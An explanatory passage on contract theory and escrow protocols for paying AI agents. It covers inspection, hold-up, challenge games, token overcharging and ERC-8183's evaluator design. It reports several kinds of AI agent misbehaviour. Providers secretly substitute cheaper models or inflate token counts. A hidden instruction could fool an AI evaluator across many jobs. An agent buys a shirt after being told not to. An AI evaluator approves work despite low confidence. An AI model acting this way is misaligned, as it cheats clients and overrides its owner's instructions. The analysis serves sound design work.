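In theory, there is no limit to these savings. Holmstrom noted in a footnote that an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough if the signal is precise and the penalties are high enough. Saig and colleagues also find that no best contract exists when the client promises a large payment for good results after an inspection, because the client can always save more by promising a higher payment and inspecting less often.

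They suggest two realistic restrictions, either of which restores a best contract. One is that the client can't commit to inspecting with a given probability, since the provider would find such a promise hard to enforce. The other is that an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it above what the provider would have received without one. Deposits also have practical limits, since a small provider with enough money to do a $60 job may not have another $525 to lock up while it waits for a verdict.

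Saig and colleagues also consider a client that starts with a cheap check and uses the result to decide whether to buy an expensive one. For instance, the client could look at the length of an answer before deciding whether to pay a person to read it. In their tests on question answering and code generation, these contracts did better than contracts that always used the same checks.

### Clients who can leave at any time

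So far the job has had a fixed size, but many AI services run month by month or request by request, and the customer can stop at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that this freedom can make contracts fail that would otherwise work.

One such contract pays a large sum only if every task succeeds. For a fixed number of tasks, this gets good work for the lowest average payment. But if the client switches to another provider after the first failure, the relationship always ends with a failure, so the provider never gets paid. A provider that expects this will use the cheap model from the start.

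Paying for each success fails with a different kind of client, one that needs a single success and then leaves. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower expected cost per success. Velasevic and colleagues illustrate this with a software-engineering benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%. Opus cost about 3.4 times as much, so a provider paid this way would use Sonnet.

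Their solution is to pay a fixed sum if, when the client leaves, the results so far are at least as likely under the good model as under the cheap one. The sum must be large enough for every rule the client might use to decide when to leave. For each rule, they divide the provider's saving from using the cheap model by the "total variation distance" between the two models' results, which is the largest q − f that any test of those results could achieve. The required payment is the largest of these figures. This is the same kind of calculation as 50/(q − f), but for the worst possible time to stop.

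The client can also make the test more lenient, which guarantees that an honest provider will rarely miss out on payment, no matter when the client leaves. This protection costs money because a more lenient test distinguishes good work from bad less well, so more money has to depend on the result.

Velasevic and colleagues designed these contracts to deter the use of one cheaper model, which doesn't guarantee that they deter the use of others. In their benchmark data, though, a contract meant to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than Sonnet 3.7 also made Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than every other Claude model on the leaderboard.

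### Work that the contract doesn't measure

A client may also care about things the evaluator never checks. The provider could return accurate labels but handle the customers' private messages carelessly, or fail to mention that some messages describe a dangerous product fault. If careful handling and accurate labelling draw on the same budget, a stronger reward for accuracy can make the provider neglect careful handling.

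Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. When the tasks compete for the worker's attention, raising the pay for one draws effort away from the rest. If an important task can't be measured at all, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonuses. Their example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

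Holmström's Nobel lecture describes a more extreme case at Wells Fargo. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers, and some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström considers the damage to its reputation much larger.

The fixed wage is a poor fit for the labelling job. It works in the model because the worker puts in some effort even without a bonus, as many salaried employees do. A provider that cares only about profit would take the money and use the shortcut.

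Holmstrom and Milgrom's other suggestion, which may be more useful for AI agents, is to group tasks by how easy they are to measure and give each group to a different worker, so that strong rewards for measurable tasks don't distract anyone from the rest. A client could hire one agent to label messages under a contract with strong incentives, and use a provider it already trusts to look for dangerous faults. Splitting a job between two agents should be cheaper than splitting it between two employees, but both agents would see the private messages.

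### What happens when providers charge by the token

Most companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of text that can be a word, part of a word or a single character. The bill therefore depends on a count that the provider itself reports. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. If a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can claim that it produced four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

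Requiring the provider to publish the probabilities that the model assigned to each token would expose the most obvious overcharging, since a model would almost never produce some of these divisions. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible-looking division is computationally hard, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. They wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens and reports the result only if it looks plausible. With one small Llama model, a provider using this program could overcharge customers by up to 11.2%, although this fell to 1.8% and then 0.28% under tighter settings that restricted the model to more likely tokens.

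Competition can make overreporting worse, because a provider that inflates its token counts can advertise a lower price per token and attract customers from honest competitors.

They propose charging by the character, so that the customer can check the bill by counting. They prove that if the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, the only way to remove the incentive to misreport is to base the price on the characters in the text. Charging this way doesn't stop the provider from using a cheaper model to write the text.

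*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyzes a provider that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens to spend on a task. The provider receives a fixed share of the result's value rather than a payment per token. In their model, each additional token improves quality less than the one before, so the provider stops when its share of the next improvement no longer covers the cost. At a low share, it uses the cheap model. If the better model is worth using at all, there is usually a threshold share at which the provider switches to it.

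If only one model is available and a share of τ is just enough to make the provider start work, the client's best offer is √τ. For example, if the provider would start at 4%, the client should offer 20%, which gets it 80% of the quality the model could reach with unlimited tokens. With two models, the client may do better by offering just enough to make the provider switch models. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the contract model to six pairs of open-weight language models on mathematics and general exam questions. Simple learning programs in the roles of client and provider ended up close to the predicted contracts.

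Paying a share of the value removes the incentive to waste tokens, but somebody still has to measure that value. Sreenivas and Larson treat measuring quality as outside their paper's scope.

### The prize for a false verdict

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator's errors are honest mistakes, but the money that makes careful work worthwhile also gives both parties a reason to corrupt the evaluator.

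If the evaluator is perfectly accurate, a provider gains from taking the shortcut and buying an approval when the bribe is below $50. Mistaken rejections make honest work less attractive, which raises this limit to 50 + f(100 + D), where f is the share of good files wrongly rejected and D is the deposit. If the evaluator wrongly rejects a tenth of good files and there is no deposit, the limit is $60.

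Once the provider has delivered the file, the verdict is worth more than that. The provider has already spent its money on the work, so an approval now means receiving $100 instead of losing its deposit, D. A provider that expects a rejection would therefore pay up to $100 + D to change it. The client has a similar motive to buy a false rejection, which saves it $100 and also earns it D if the contract gives it the lost deposit.

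To be safe from bribes at every stage, the contract needs a cost of corruption of at least 100 + D. Deterring the shortcut requires 100 + D to be at least 50/(q − f). Putting these together gives

cost of corruption ≥ 100 + D ≥ 50 / (q − f).

A less accurate evaluator has to be harder to corrupt, because the contract needs a larger stake to make up for its mistakes. Inspecting less often to save money has the same effect, because it also requires a larger stake. With a deposit of $4,900, a perfect inspector needs to check only one file in a hundred, but a provider facing rejection would gain $5,000 by getting the verdict changed. Without a deposit, the provider would gain only $100, but inspections cost an average of $30 per job.

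If the contract destroys lost deposits or sends them to someone else, the client has less motive to reject work falsely, because it gains only $100 from doing so. This doesn't change the provider's motive to get its own deposit back.

The calculation also changes if one evaluator decides many jobs. A human evaluator might want a separate bribe for each job, but a hidden instruction that fools an AI evaluator once may keep working at almost no extra cost. If the same trick works on 1,000 labelling jobs, the provider can weigh the cost of finding it against $100,000 in payments plus all the deposits.

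## Terms that cannot be written down or checked by a third party

The evaluator in the calculations above could make mistakes, but it had a standard to check against, because the contract defined good work as correct labels. Few contracts cover everything that matters to the parties. The terms of the labelling job might not specify what the provider should do if 300 of the messages turn out to be in Portuguese, or if some contain customers' card numbers. Economists call such a contract incomplete, because a complete one would specify the payment for every action in every possible situation.

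### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons economists and lawyers have given for why contracts are incomplete. People fail to foresee some events, and writing terms for those they do foresee takes time and money. Enforcement also costs money, since each extra term is one more thing for the parties to prove and argue about. Contracts also leave out some facts that can be observed but not verified at a reasonable cost.

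Some gaps in a contract are deliberate. The parties may expect to know more later and leave a term to be renegotiated, or leave it for a court to fill in. One party may also leave out a term to avoid revealing a weakness. A provider that knows its model handles Portuguese badly has a reason not to propose a clause about Portuguese messages, since the proposal would alert the client.

AI agents should make drafting much cheaper, because a language model can list a hundred unlikely events and write a clause for each. It can just as easily write "the provider must take as much care as a skilled human", but an escrow program still can't check whether the provider did.

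### Hold-up

Suppose no third party can tell whether the labels are good. If the client agreed to a fixed price for any file with 10,000 rows, the provider could label carelessly and still be paid, so the parties leave the price open until the work is finished. The provider spends $60 on careful labels, shows the client a sample and keeps the rest of the file until they agree on a price.

The labels are worth $110 to this client and nothing to anyone else. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, they split the $110 evenly and the provider gets $55. The provider has already spent its $60, so accepting $55 is better than getting nothing, but it still loses $5. A provider that foresees this won't start the job, and the $50 of value it would have created is lost.

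In the hold-up problem, one party spends money that pays off only within a particular deal, and the other party then uses this to demand better terms, unless it holds back in the hope of future business.

*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) discusses a well-known case in which the Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents per salmon. Once in Alaska, the fishermen refused to work unless the company raised the $50 to $100, and it agreed. A trial court enforced the new terms, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 1902. Later research found evidence that the fishermen were exploiting the company's position, but also evidence that they had a fair complaint about poor nets. Renegotiation is hard for courts to deal with because a new price can be a sensible response to changed circumstances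 or the result of a threat.

Hold-up can also reduce the value of a deal that goes ahead. Holden and Malani illustrate this with invented numbers for Apple and Corning, which makes glass for phones. Apple can spend $5 to raise the value of a batch of glass from $32 to $40, and Corning can spend $5 to cut its production cost from $16 to $10. Both investments are worthwhile. But if the companies set the price afterwards and split every gain evenly, Apple gets back only $4 of its $5 and Corning only $3. Neither invests, so the deal creates $16 of value instead of $20 net of the investments.

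### Ownership and renegotiation

In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed using ownership to settle what a contract can't cover. Somebody must have the right to decide those matters, and the owner of an asset has that right. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarize the theory, ownership should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect joint profit more.

In the labelling job, that party is probably the provider. If it owned the system that uses the labels, it would collect the full $110 from careful work and wouldn't need a contract about quality. But no company would sell its customer service system to get a $100 job done. The client could more easily take over the provider's side by running a labelling model itself. It would then know which model it was running, but it would give up whatever a specialist could have done better or more cheaply.

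In Hart and John Moore's 1988 model of renegotiation, a court can see whether the parties traded but not what the good was worth or what it cost. Once the parties learn these facts, each can send the other a new price offer. The original price stands unless one of them shows the court an offer from the other. The first contract therefore sets the starting point for any later bargaining.

Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey showed in 1994 that a well-chosen default can remove hold-up. Holden and Malani apply their method to the glass example. Corning gets the right to insist on selling five-sixths of a batch for $23.33, and Apple gets the right to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer to replace that sale. Under the default sale, cutting its cost by $6 a batch saves Corning $5, enough to cover its investment. Apple's offer only has to match what Corning would get from the default,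 so Apple keeps the whole $8 gain from its own investment. Both companies are therefore willing to invest, even though no court can observe either investment.

This method wouldn't work for the labelling job. Corning's investment lowers its own costs, whereas careful labelling costs the provider money and benefits the client. If the provider could insist on selling any file at a fixed price, it would take the shortcut and still demand that price.

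### A game that rewards honest reports

A more ambitious approach makes the parties reveal what they both know. In the simplest version, based on Eric Maskin's 1977 work, both parties announce the quality at the same time and pay a heavy fine if their answers differ. There is then an equilibrium in which both tell the truth, but there are also equilibria in which both tell the same lie.

In 1988, John Moore and Rafael Repullo solved this problem with a game played in stages, in which honesty is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In 1999, Maskin and Jean Tirole used a three-stage game of this kind to show that parties can write a contract that overcomes unverifiability. If they were right, hold-up would no longer be a good reason for one company to own another's assets.

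In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested a version in which a seller has a good worth either 70 or 20 to a buyer. Both know the value and want the price to be half of it.

1. The buyer announces that the good is worth 70 or 20.
2. The seller can accept this, in which case the buyer pays half the announced value. The seller can also challenge it.
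3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and gets a new offer. The new price is 25 if the buyer announced 20, and 75 if the buyer announced 70.
4. If the buyer accepts the new offer, the seller receives both the new price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 25, and a third party destroys the good.

The table shows what the buyer and then the seller end up with.

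| True value | Announced value | No challenge | Challenge, buyer accepts | Challenge, buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 35, 35 | −30, 100 | −25, −25 |
| 70 | 20 | 60, 10 | 20, 50 | −25, −25 |
| 20 | 20 | 10, 10 | −30, 50 | −25, −25 |

Suppose the good is worth 70 and the buyer announces 20. If the seller challenges, the buyer does best to accept the new offer, because accepting leaves the buyer with 20 and refusing leaves −25. The seller will therefore challenge, since that yields 50 instead of the 10 from not challenging. A buyer who foresees this expects 20 from lying and 35 from telling the truth.

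A buyer who truthfully says the good is worth 20 would refuse to pay 25 for it after a challenge. The seller would then lose 25, so the seller does not challenge an honest buyer.

The new offer works as a test because a buyer who announced 20 will accept it only if the good is worth more than 20 to them. A smart contract could run the game, since it would need to see only the announcements and payments. A buyer who refuses the offer must also go without the good, which is harder to ensure with digital work. A client that already has a copy of the labels would lose nothing by refusing, so the provider could show it only a sample until the game was over.

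### What a little doubt does to the game

The argument requires the quality to be common knowledge, meaning that both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) proved in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* that even tiny departures from common knowledge can break such games.

In the game above, suppose that the two values are equally likely and that each party gets a separate signal of the value that is right 95% of the time. A buyer with a low signal honestly announces 20, and the seller challenges. If sellers challenge only when their own signal is high, the buyer knows that the two signals conflict. Because the signals are equally reliable, the good is worth 45 on average, so the buyer accepts the new offer of 25.

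But then a seller with a low signal can also challenge an honest buyer and expect to get 50 instead of 10, so honest play by both sides is no longer an equilibrium. More accurate signals don't help, because the average is still 45 whenever the signals conflict.

Changing the numbers or adding stages doesn't remove the problem. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues show that it affects every staged game meant to implement a rule that violates Maskin monotonicity. This condition requires the outcome to stay the same when the facts change, unless the change makes that outcome less attractive to someone compared with the alternatives. A price that rises with quality violates it. When the good's value rises from 20 to 70, buying it for 10 is no less attractive to either party than before, yet the price is supposed to rise to 35. For any such rule, some arbitrarily small doubts create an additional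 equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that this result allows for too many kinds of doubt, since people usually know their own preferences better than others do. That objection is reasonable when the uncertainty is about a buyer's tastes. But in the labelling job it is about the work, and the client has seen only a sample while the provider knows which model it ran.

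### The game in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues ran their main experiment with 348 students in Melbourne, who played for money. In each round, the buyer received a sealed container worth 70 or 20, and buyer and seller each saw a ball drawn from it. In one version, a red ball always meant 70 and a blue ball always meant 20. In the others, 5% or 10% of the balls had the wrong colour.

When there was no doubt about the good's value, the later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of honest announcements. Buyers accepted the new offer more than 90% of the time after a lie and always refused it after telling the truth. But buyers whose good was worth 70 still lied more than 30% of the time.

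Lying was a poor choice for a buyer with the better good, who earns about 32 on average from honesty and 24 from lying if sellers challenge 5% of honest announcements and 90% of lies. But many buyers expected sellers to challenge them even if they told the truth. An honest buyer loses 25 if challenged, while a liar still makes 20. Even a buyer who is certain that the seller will challenge a lie would expect to earn more by lying if they think the chance of a challenge after an honest announcement is higher than one in four.

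A follow-up experiment measured these beliefs by paying people for accurate answers. Most of the liars expected to earn more by lying, but so did most of the people who told the truth. Much of the honesty therefore seems to have come from the students' preference for it rather than the game's incentives.

Introducing doubt by making 5% or 10% of the balls the wrong colour raised the proportion of lies by 15 to 25 percentage points, and the proportion didn't fall as the students gained experience. In a further test, making just 1% of the balls the wrong colour increased lying as much as 5% did.

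The researchers also tried a simpler game in which the seller couldn't challenge a buyer who announced 70. This greatly reduced lying when there was no doubt about the value, but lying remained common when there was some doubt.

AI agents may be better than students at working through the stages, but the students mostly handled the later stages well. The trouble came from what they believed about each other. An agent that meets unfamiliar agents in an open market has good reason to be similarly suspicious, and if it cares only about profit, it will lie when it expects to gain from lying.

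### What smart contracts add

The challenge game also needs penalties that the parties can't cancel. Suppose the seller challenges a buyer who honestly announced 20. The buyer should refuse the new offer, but this costs each of them 25 and destroys the good, so both would prefer to call off the challenge and trade. If the seller expects them to do that, a false challenge is no longer risky. Ordinary contracts do little to prevent this, because courts often refuse to enforce penalties larger than the actual damage.

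Holden and Malani argue that smart contracts can solve this problem. A program that already controls the parties' money takes the penalty automatically, and neither the parties nor a court can stop it in practice. To prevent the parties from getting the money back, the program could send it to randomly generated accounts and publish the keys, so that anyone could take it.

The parties could still try to undo the penalty through a second contract that compensates the loser. Holden and Malani suggest that the program could detect this by monitoring the parties' messages and bank accounts, but they acknowledge that it would miss in-person conversations. Messages between AI agents are easier to record, but an agent's owner can open a new account under another name.

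They also point out that honest mistakes become binding and that penalties work only if the parties have enough money to pay them. Smart contracts also don't remove the need for common knowledge, although Holden and Malani think a public record of transactions might help somewhat.

*Refundable Deposits* (2026) addresses the related problem of sustaining cooperation when the parties will meet only a fixed number of times. It suggests that a smart contract could hold the deposits, including for AI agents that bargain repeatedly. The method needs an intermediary that commits to a refund rule and stays solvent, so it "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it".

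Commitment is enough if the program can also check the disputed fact. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) describes a sale of a digital good in which both sides put up deposits and honesty is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The good must be a file that a hash function can turn into a short fingerprint, so the contract can detect when a seller sends falsified data. A matching fingerprint would show that the client received the promised file, but the labels in that file could still be wrong.

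Smart contracts can also undermine a game that would otherwise work. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) notes that the parties to a blockchain escrow can deploy their own programs to bind themselves to a strategy. In the challenge game, a buyer could lock 50 in a second program that gives the money away if the buyer ever accepts a new offer. Accepting after a lie would then leave the buyer with −30, so the buyer would refuse and lose only 25.

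A seller who sees this program won't challenge, because a challenge would now cost 25 instead of bringing in 50. The buyer can then announce 20 for a good worth 70 and make 60. This resembles Jackson and Wilkie's result that players use binding promises to change a game in their own favour. To prevent this, the parties would have to rule out outside commitments as well as side deals, and the escrow program may be unable to detect either.

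### Filling gaps with shared norms

Smart contracts also change what happens when the terms don't cover an event. In another example from Holden and Malani, a seller agrees to deliver a widget on Friday for $100 or pay $150 if it fails. On Tuesday, a hurricane destroys its factory. A court might excuse the seller because the parties would have agreed to an exception if they had thought of it. A smart contract would transfer the $150 anyway. Holden and Malani see this predictability as an advantage and suggest that parties could adopt standard code to fill common gaps, but that code would cover a hurricane only if its programmers had anticipated one.

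Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people can rely on incomplete contracts only because law and custom fill the gaps. They imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. When a vase later appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she breaks it she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over.

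They are mainly concerned with training AI systems, whose reward functions have gaps much like those in contracts. They conjecture that a reliable solution will require AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and treat that condemnation as a reason not to take those actions. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment.

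Language models have made the prediction part look much easier than it did in 2018. A model that finds card numbers in customer messages can probably work out that it shouldn't publish them, even if its contract doesn't forbid it. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, agree that models pick up many norms from their training data, but stress that norms depend on context. For example, a model might recommend a bar to someone in a place where alcohol is prohibited.

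An agent that understands a norm may still have no reason to follow it. A worker who breaks a vase has to pay for it, but an agent loses nothing by breaking an unwritten rule unless its training penalizes this, its owner is liable or the payment is reduced. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think outside penalties are difficult to apply to AI systems, and look instead to an artificial counterpart of guilt or shame. This could work for a company that trains its own agent. It offers less protection to a client that hires someone else's agent, because the client can't see how the owner trained it, and the owner may earn more from an agent that breaks unwritten rules.

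People who sign incomplete contracts expect a neutral process to settle whatever the terms leave open. Agents have less custom to draw on than people do, so it isn't obvious, for instance, whether a provider may pass a client's messages to a cheaper subcontractor or keep them to train its own model. Even if the client's agent and the provider's agent both understand the norms, each may argue for the interpretation that benefits its side.

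The parties could agree in advance to let an AI judge interpret the contract, as an AI model did in Wyse and colleagues' board game. In the labelling job, the judge might reasonably decide that the contract requires careful labels for the Portuguese messages too. It would then have to find out whether the provider had labelled them carefully.

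## How escrow protocols release money between agents

Escrow protocols for AI agents mostly leave it to the evaluator named in the contract to judge whether the work is good. They specify how the money moves after the evaluator decides, and what happens if the evaluator doesn't respond.

The main example is ERC-8183, a draft standard from February 2026 for Ethereum, a blockchain widely used for smart contracts. An ERC, or Ethereum Request for Comments, proposes a common set of functions so that programs by different developers can work together. The Ethereum Foundation introduced ERC-8183 with Virtuals, which runs a marketplace for AI agents.

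### The labelling job under ERC-8183

The client's agent creates a job by entering a description, a deadline and the address (blockchain account) of an evaluator. The evaluator can be another smart contract or the client itself. The client can name the provider when creating the job or after collecting bids.

The job then moves through the statuses below.

| Status | Who can act | What follows |
|---|---|---|
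| Open | Client or provider sets the price, then the client pays $100 into escrow | Funded |
| Open | Client cancels | Rejected |
| Funded | Provider submits its work | Submitted |
| Submitted | Evaluator approves | Completed: the provider gets $100, minus any fees |
| Funded or Submitted | Evaluator rejects | Rejected: the client gets $100 back |
| Funded or Submitted, after the deadline | Anyone triggers a refund | Expired: the client gets $100 back |

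Completed, Rejected and Expired are all final. Once the client has funded the job, it can't withdraw the money on its own before the deadline, which protects a provider that has started work.

The job record contains the three addresses, the description, the price, the deadline and the status, but not the 10,000 labels. The provider submits only 32 bytes, typically a hash of the file. The hash identifies the file but can't show whether its labels are correct.

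The draft doesn't require the reference to be a fingerprint of the file. Sun and colleagues point out that the same reference and approval can therefore accompany either good or bad work. Nobody could tell from the blockchain record alone whether the approval was a mistake.

### Who gains when something goes wrong

The table shows how the job can end, ignoring fees and assuming that the client receives the file before the verdict.

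| What happens | Provider | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work, approved | Gains $40 | Gains $10 |
| Shortcut, approved | Gains $90 | Pays $100 for a file with 2,000 wrong labels |
| Careful work, rejected | Loses $60 | Gets $100 back and keeps labels worth $110 |
| Careful work, no verdict by the deadline | Loses $60 | Gets $100 back and keeps labels worth $110 |
| No work submitted | Gains nothing | Gets $100 back, after a delay |

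The client chooses the evaluator and can choose itself. If it does, the escrow no longer protects the provider, because the client can take the labels and still recover its $100, either by rejecting them or by waiting for the deadline to pass.

With an independent evaluator, the client no longer decides the verdict, but it still gets its money back if the evaluator gives none by the deadline. A dishonest client could pay the evaluator to do nothing, or try to knock it offline until the deadline passes. If the money went to the provider by default instead, a provider that took the shortcut would have the same motive to prevent a verdict.

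A grader can also fail to return a verdict by accident. Sun and colleagues had 14 AI models grade 120 existing answers, then passed the verdicts of those models and of two small committees through the escrow program. Of 1,920 jobs, 232 expired without a usable verdict. Some models had given a score in the wrong format, and one often used up its text allowance before deciding. When the researchers read the badly formatted scores more leniently, 91 of the 232 jobs got a verdict, 67 of them approvals.

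The evaluator can also be corrupted in the provider's favour. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to attack this kind of evaluator. A provider can bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. An attacker can also fill the pool of candidates with evaluators it controls, or insert a malicious evaluator while the assignment is still in progress.

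ERC-8183 doesn't require a deposit from the provider, so the provider can lose only the $100 price. The earlier condition for deterring the shortcut then becomes (q − f) × 100 ≥ 50. The evaluator therefore has to reject bad work at least 50 percentage points more often than good work.

The sample code published with the draft makes accurate evaluation less likely. In the March 2026 version, an operator can set an evaluator fee as a percentage of the price, but the code pays it only if the evaluator approves the work. With a 5% fee on a $100 job, an evaluator earns $5 by approving the labels unread and nothing by rejecting them. Checking 50 labels costs 30 cents, and the evaluator loses the $5 if it then rejects the work. Unless it cares about its reputation, its best choice is to approve everything.

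Three other details of the draft and this code matter for incentives:

- The client can attach a hook, an extra program that runs before and after most steps. A hook can block an approval until the deadline passes, and the client then gets its refund. The sample code accepts only hooks that its administrator has approved, but the draft leaves such a list optional.
- The evaluator can still approve work after the deadline if nobody has collected the refund. Sun and colleagues tried both orders, and the money went to whichever side's transaction came first. A client could set a program to claim the refund the moment the deadline passes.
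- The draft requires the program to check that the client is paying the price it expects, but the sample code leaves this check out. A provider could raise the price just before the client pays, up to the amount that the client has allowed the program to withdraw.

### Why the designers kept it small

The designers argue that many jobs need only a client that locks up money, a provider that submits work, one party that confirms it, and a refund if that fails. A small program is easier to build on, and anyone who wants bidding, reputation checks or unusual fees can add them through hooks. The refund is the only step hooks can't affect, so a faulty or malicious one can't trap the client's money forever.

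The draft warns that this choice lets a malicious evaluator approve or reject as it likes, and that there is "no dispute resolution or arbitration". For valuable jobs, it recommends relying on the evaluator's reputation or requiring the evaluator to put up a deposit.

In the *ERC-8183* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a forum where developers discuss proposed standards, one critic asked why a rejection has to end the job, since a client might want to give the same escrowed money to a second provider. A designer replied that providers can revise their work before submitting it, and that submitting means "this is my best work". The critic answered that only some jobs need this rule, so it belongs in the evaluator's program rather than in a general standard.

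The designer's argument is strongest when the provider gets useful feedback before submitting its work. It doesn't help a provider whose good work the evaluator rejects by mistake.

### Proposed remedies

In Sun and colleagues' tests, the most effective fix was to let the provider trigger the check. They ran the escrow program on four jobs, each asking for the hash of a document. They deliberately caused each kind of failure, so their results show what the program permits, not how often failures occur.

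| Who or what decides | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator that can sign any verdict | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that checks the hash, run only by its operator | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the provider can also run | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

An automatic hash check stopped every payment for bad work, but good work still went unpaid when the operator didn't run the check. Letting the provider run it as well solved that problem. This version used between 3 and 21 times as much gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, as a simple approval. The same kind of check wouldn't work for labeling customer messages, because a program can't compute the right label exactly, as it can a hash.

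For work that needs judgement, the operator of one reputation service suggests that the evaluator post its verdict to a separate contract, where anyone could use it to complete the job. A brief outage would then no longer block the payment, although the evaluator could still refuse to post a verdict.

A different team would pick evaluators at random, favoring those with larger deposits, and confiscate the deposits of bad ones. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread notes that a deposit deters corruption only if it exceeds what the evaluator could gain by cheating. Someone also has to establish that the evaluator was wrong, which again requires verifying what the agent did.

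The same project replaced the percentage fee for small jobs with a fixed fee per evaluation, according to a post in the *ERC-8183* thread. If the evaluator also receives this fee for rejections, it no longer has a reason to prefer approval, but it could still collect the fee without checking anything.

An evaluator also has no way to report that it can't judge a job. One evaluator approved a job even though its own confidence rating was "insufficient". A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread asked whether the standard needs an "abstain" option. Abstaining would be more honest than guessing, but the parties would still need a rule for who gets the money.

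### What has changed since February

OKX announced in *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce* that it was joining the Ethereum Foundation and Virtuals as a co-author. It planned to add transactions that don't require agents to hold the blockchain's own currency, more flexible fees, and payment in stages.

Staged payment would limit the damage from a bad verdict. If the client paid for the labels in ten batches of 1,000, the provider could stop after one unfair rejection and lose $6 instead of $60. None of the additions changes who decides whether the work is good. OKX also says ERC-8183 defines how agents resolve disputes, but the draft has no dispute process.

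Sun and colleagues tested a version they accessed in August 2026, when it was still a draft. It still relied on one evaluator, without a deposit, and refunded the client after the deadline. That month, participants in the *ERC-8183* thread agreed that the verdict should remain a simple yes or no, so anyone combining several evaluators would do so before sending the verdict to the escrow program. They also wanted the optional "reason" field to contain a fingerprint of the evidence in a standard form, so others can check which evidence the evaluator used.

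### Proof of authorization and proof of work

Some well-known agent payment protocols establish that someone agreed to pay, but they don't check whether the provider did the job or how well.

x402, which Coinbase's developers published in 2025, lets a program pay for something on the web as it requests it. The server replies to the request with a price, using the web's existing status code 402 ("Payment Required"). The agent signs a payment, and a service called a facilitator usually submits it to the blockchain. This suits cheap, quick purchases. One company in the forum thread sells Instagram data this way for under $0.10 per lookup and sees no need for escrow, except perhaps for large batches.

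x402 can't avoid the question of who goes first. In Sun and colleagues' tests of its default setting, the server did the work before the payment was final, and in two cases the payment then failed. When they required payment first, the server never worked for free, but in two cases the client paid and got nothing.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates to show whether an agent had permission to spend its owner's money. For the labelling job, a mandate could prove that the owner allowed the agent to spend $100 on labels, but not that the labels were correct.

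It can be hard to establish even whether a user permitted a purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, but no record connects the charge to the instruction.

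An evaluator's approval under ERC-8183 is a kind of authorization too, because the signature proves only who approved the payment.

### Other ways to decide who gets paid

Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) works much like ERC-8183, which uses the same abbreviation. The parties sign an agreement, the client puts money into escrow, and an evaluator decides whether to release it. The operator of the reputation service reports that Virtuals' own platform did the evaluation in practice, and considers ERC-8183's separate evaluator an improvement. Sun and colleagues found no documented way for a provider to get its work accepted if the evaluator withholds approval.

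Two other proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Both come from individuals, and neither is a standard.

In the first protocol, proposed in *VCAP* (Stone, 2026), a marketplace holds the money and sends the work to a verifier. The verifier returns a signed pass or fail, with a log of its checks and a fingerprint of the evidence. A pass releases the money to the provider, and a fail refunds the client. By default, if no result arrives within 30 minutes, the money stays in escrow until a human decides. Neither side automatically profits when the verifier fails to respond, but paying a person to examine 10,000 labels could easily use up the $50 of value the job creates.

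Stone acknowledges that a marketplace has a conflict of interest if it also runs the verifier, and recommends outside verifiers that both parties agree on. A more serious weakness is that the provider's delivery message can include hints about what to check, such as a phrase that must appear on a web page, so the provider could suggest a test that its work is sure to pass. The provider can also set a flag called "auto_approve", which skips the automated check and relies on the provider's word. A marketplace would have to ignore such hints unless the client had agreed to them.

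Stone treats AP2 only as a way to prove authorization and doesn't assume it handles escrow or refunds, while Mao and colleagues describe it as supporting escrow.

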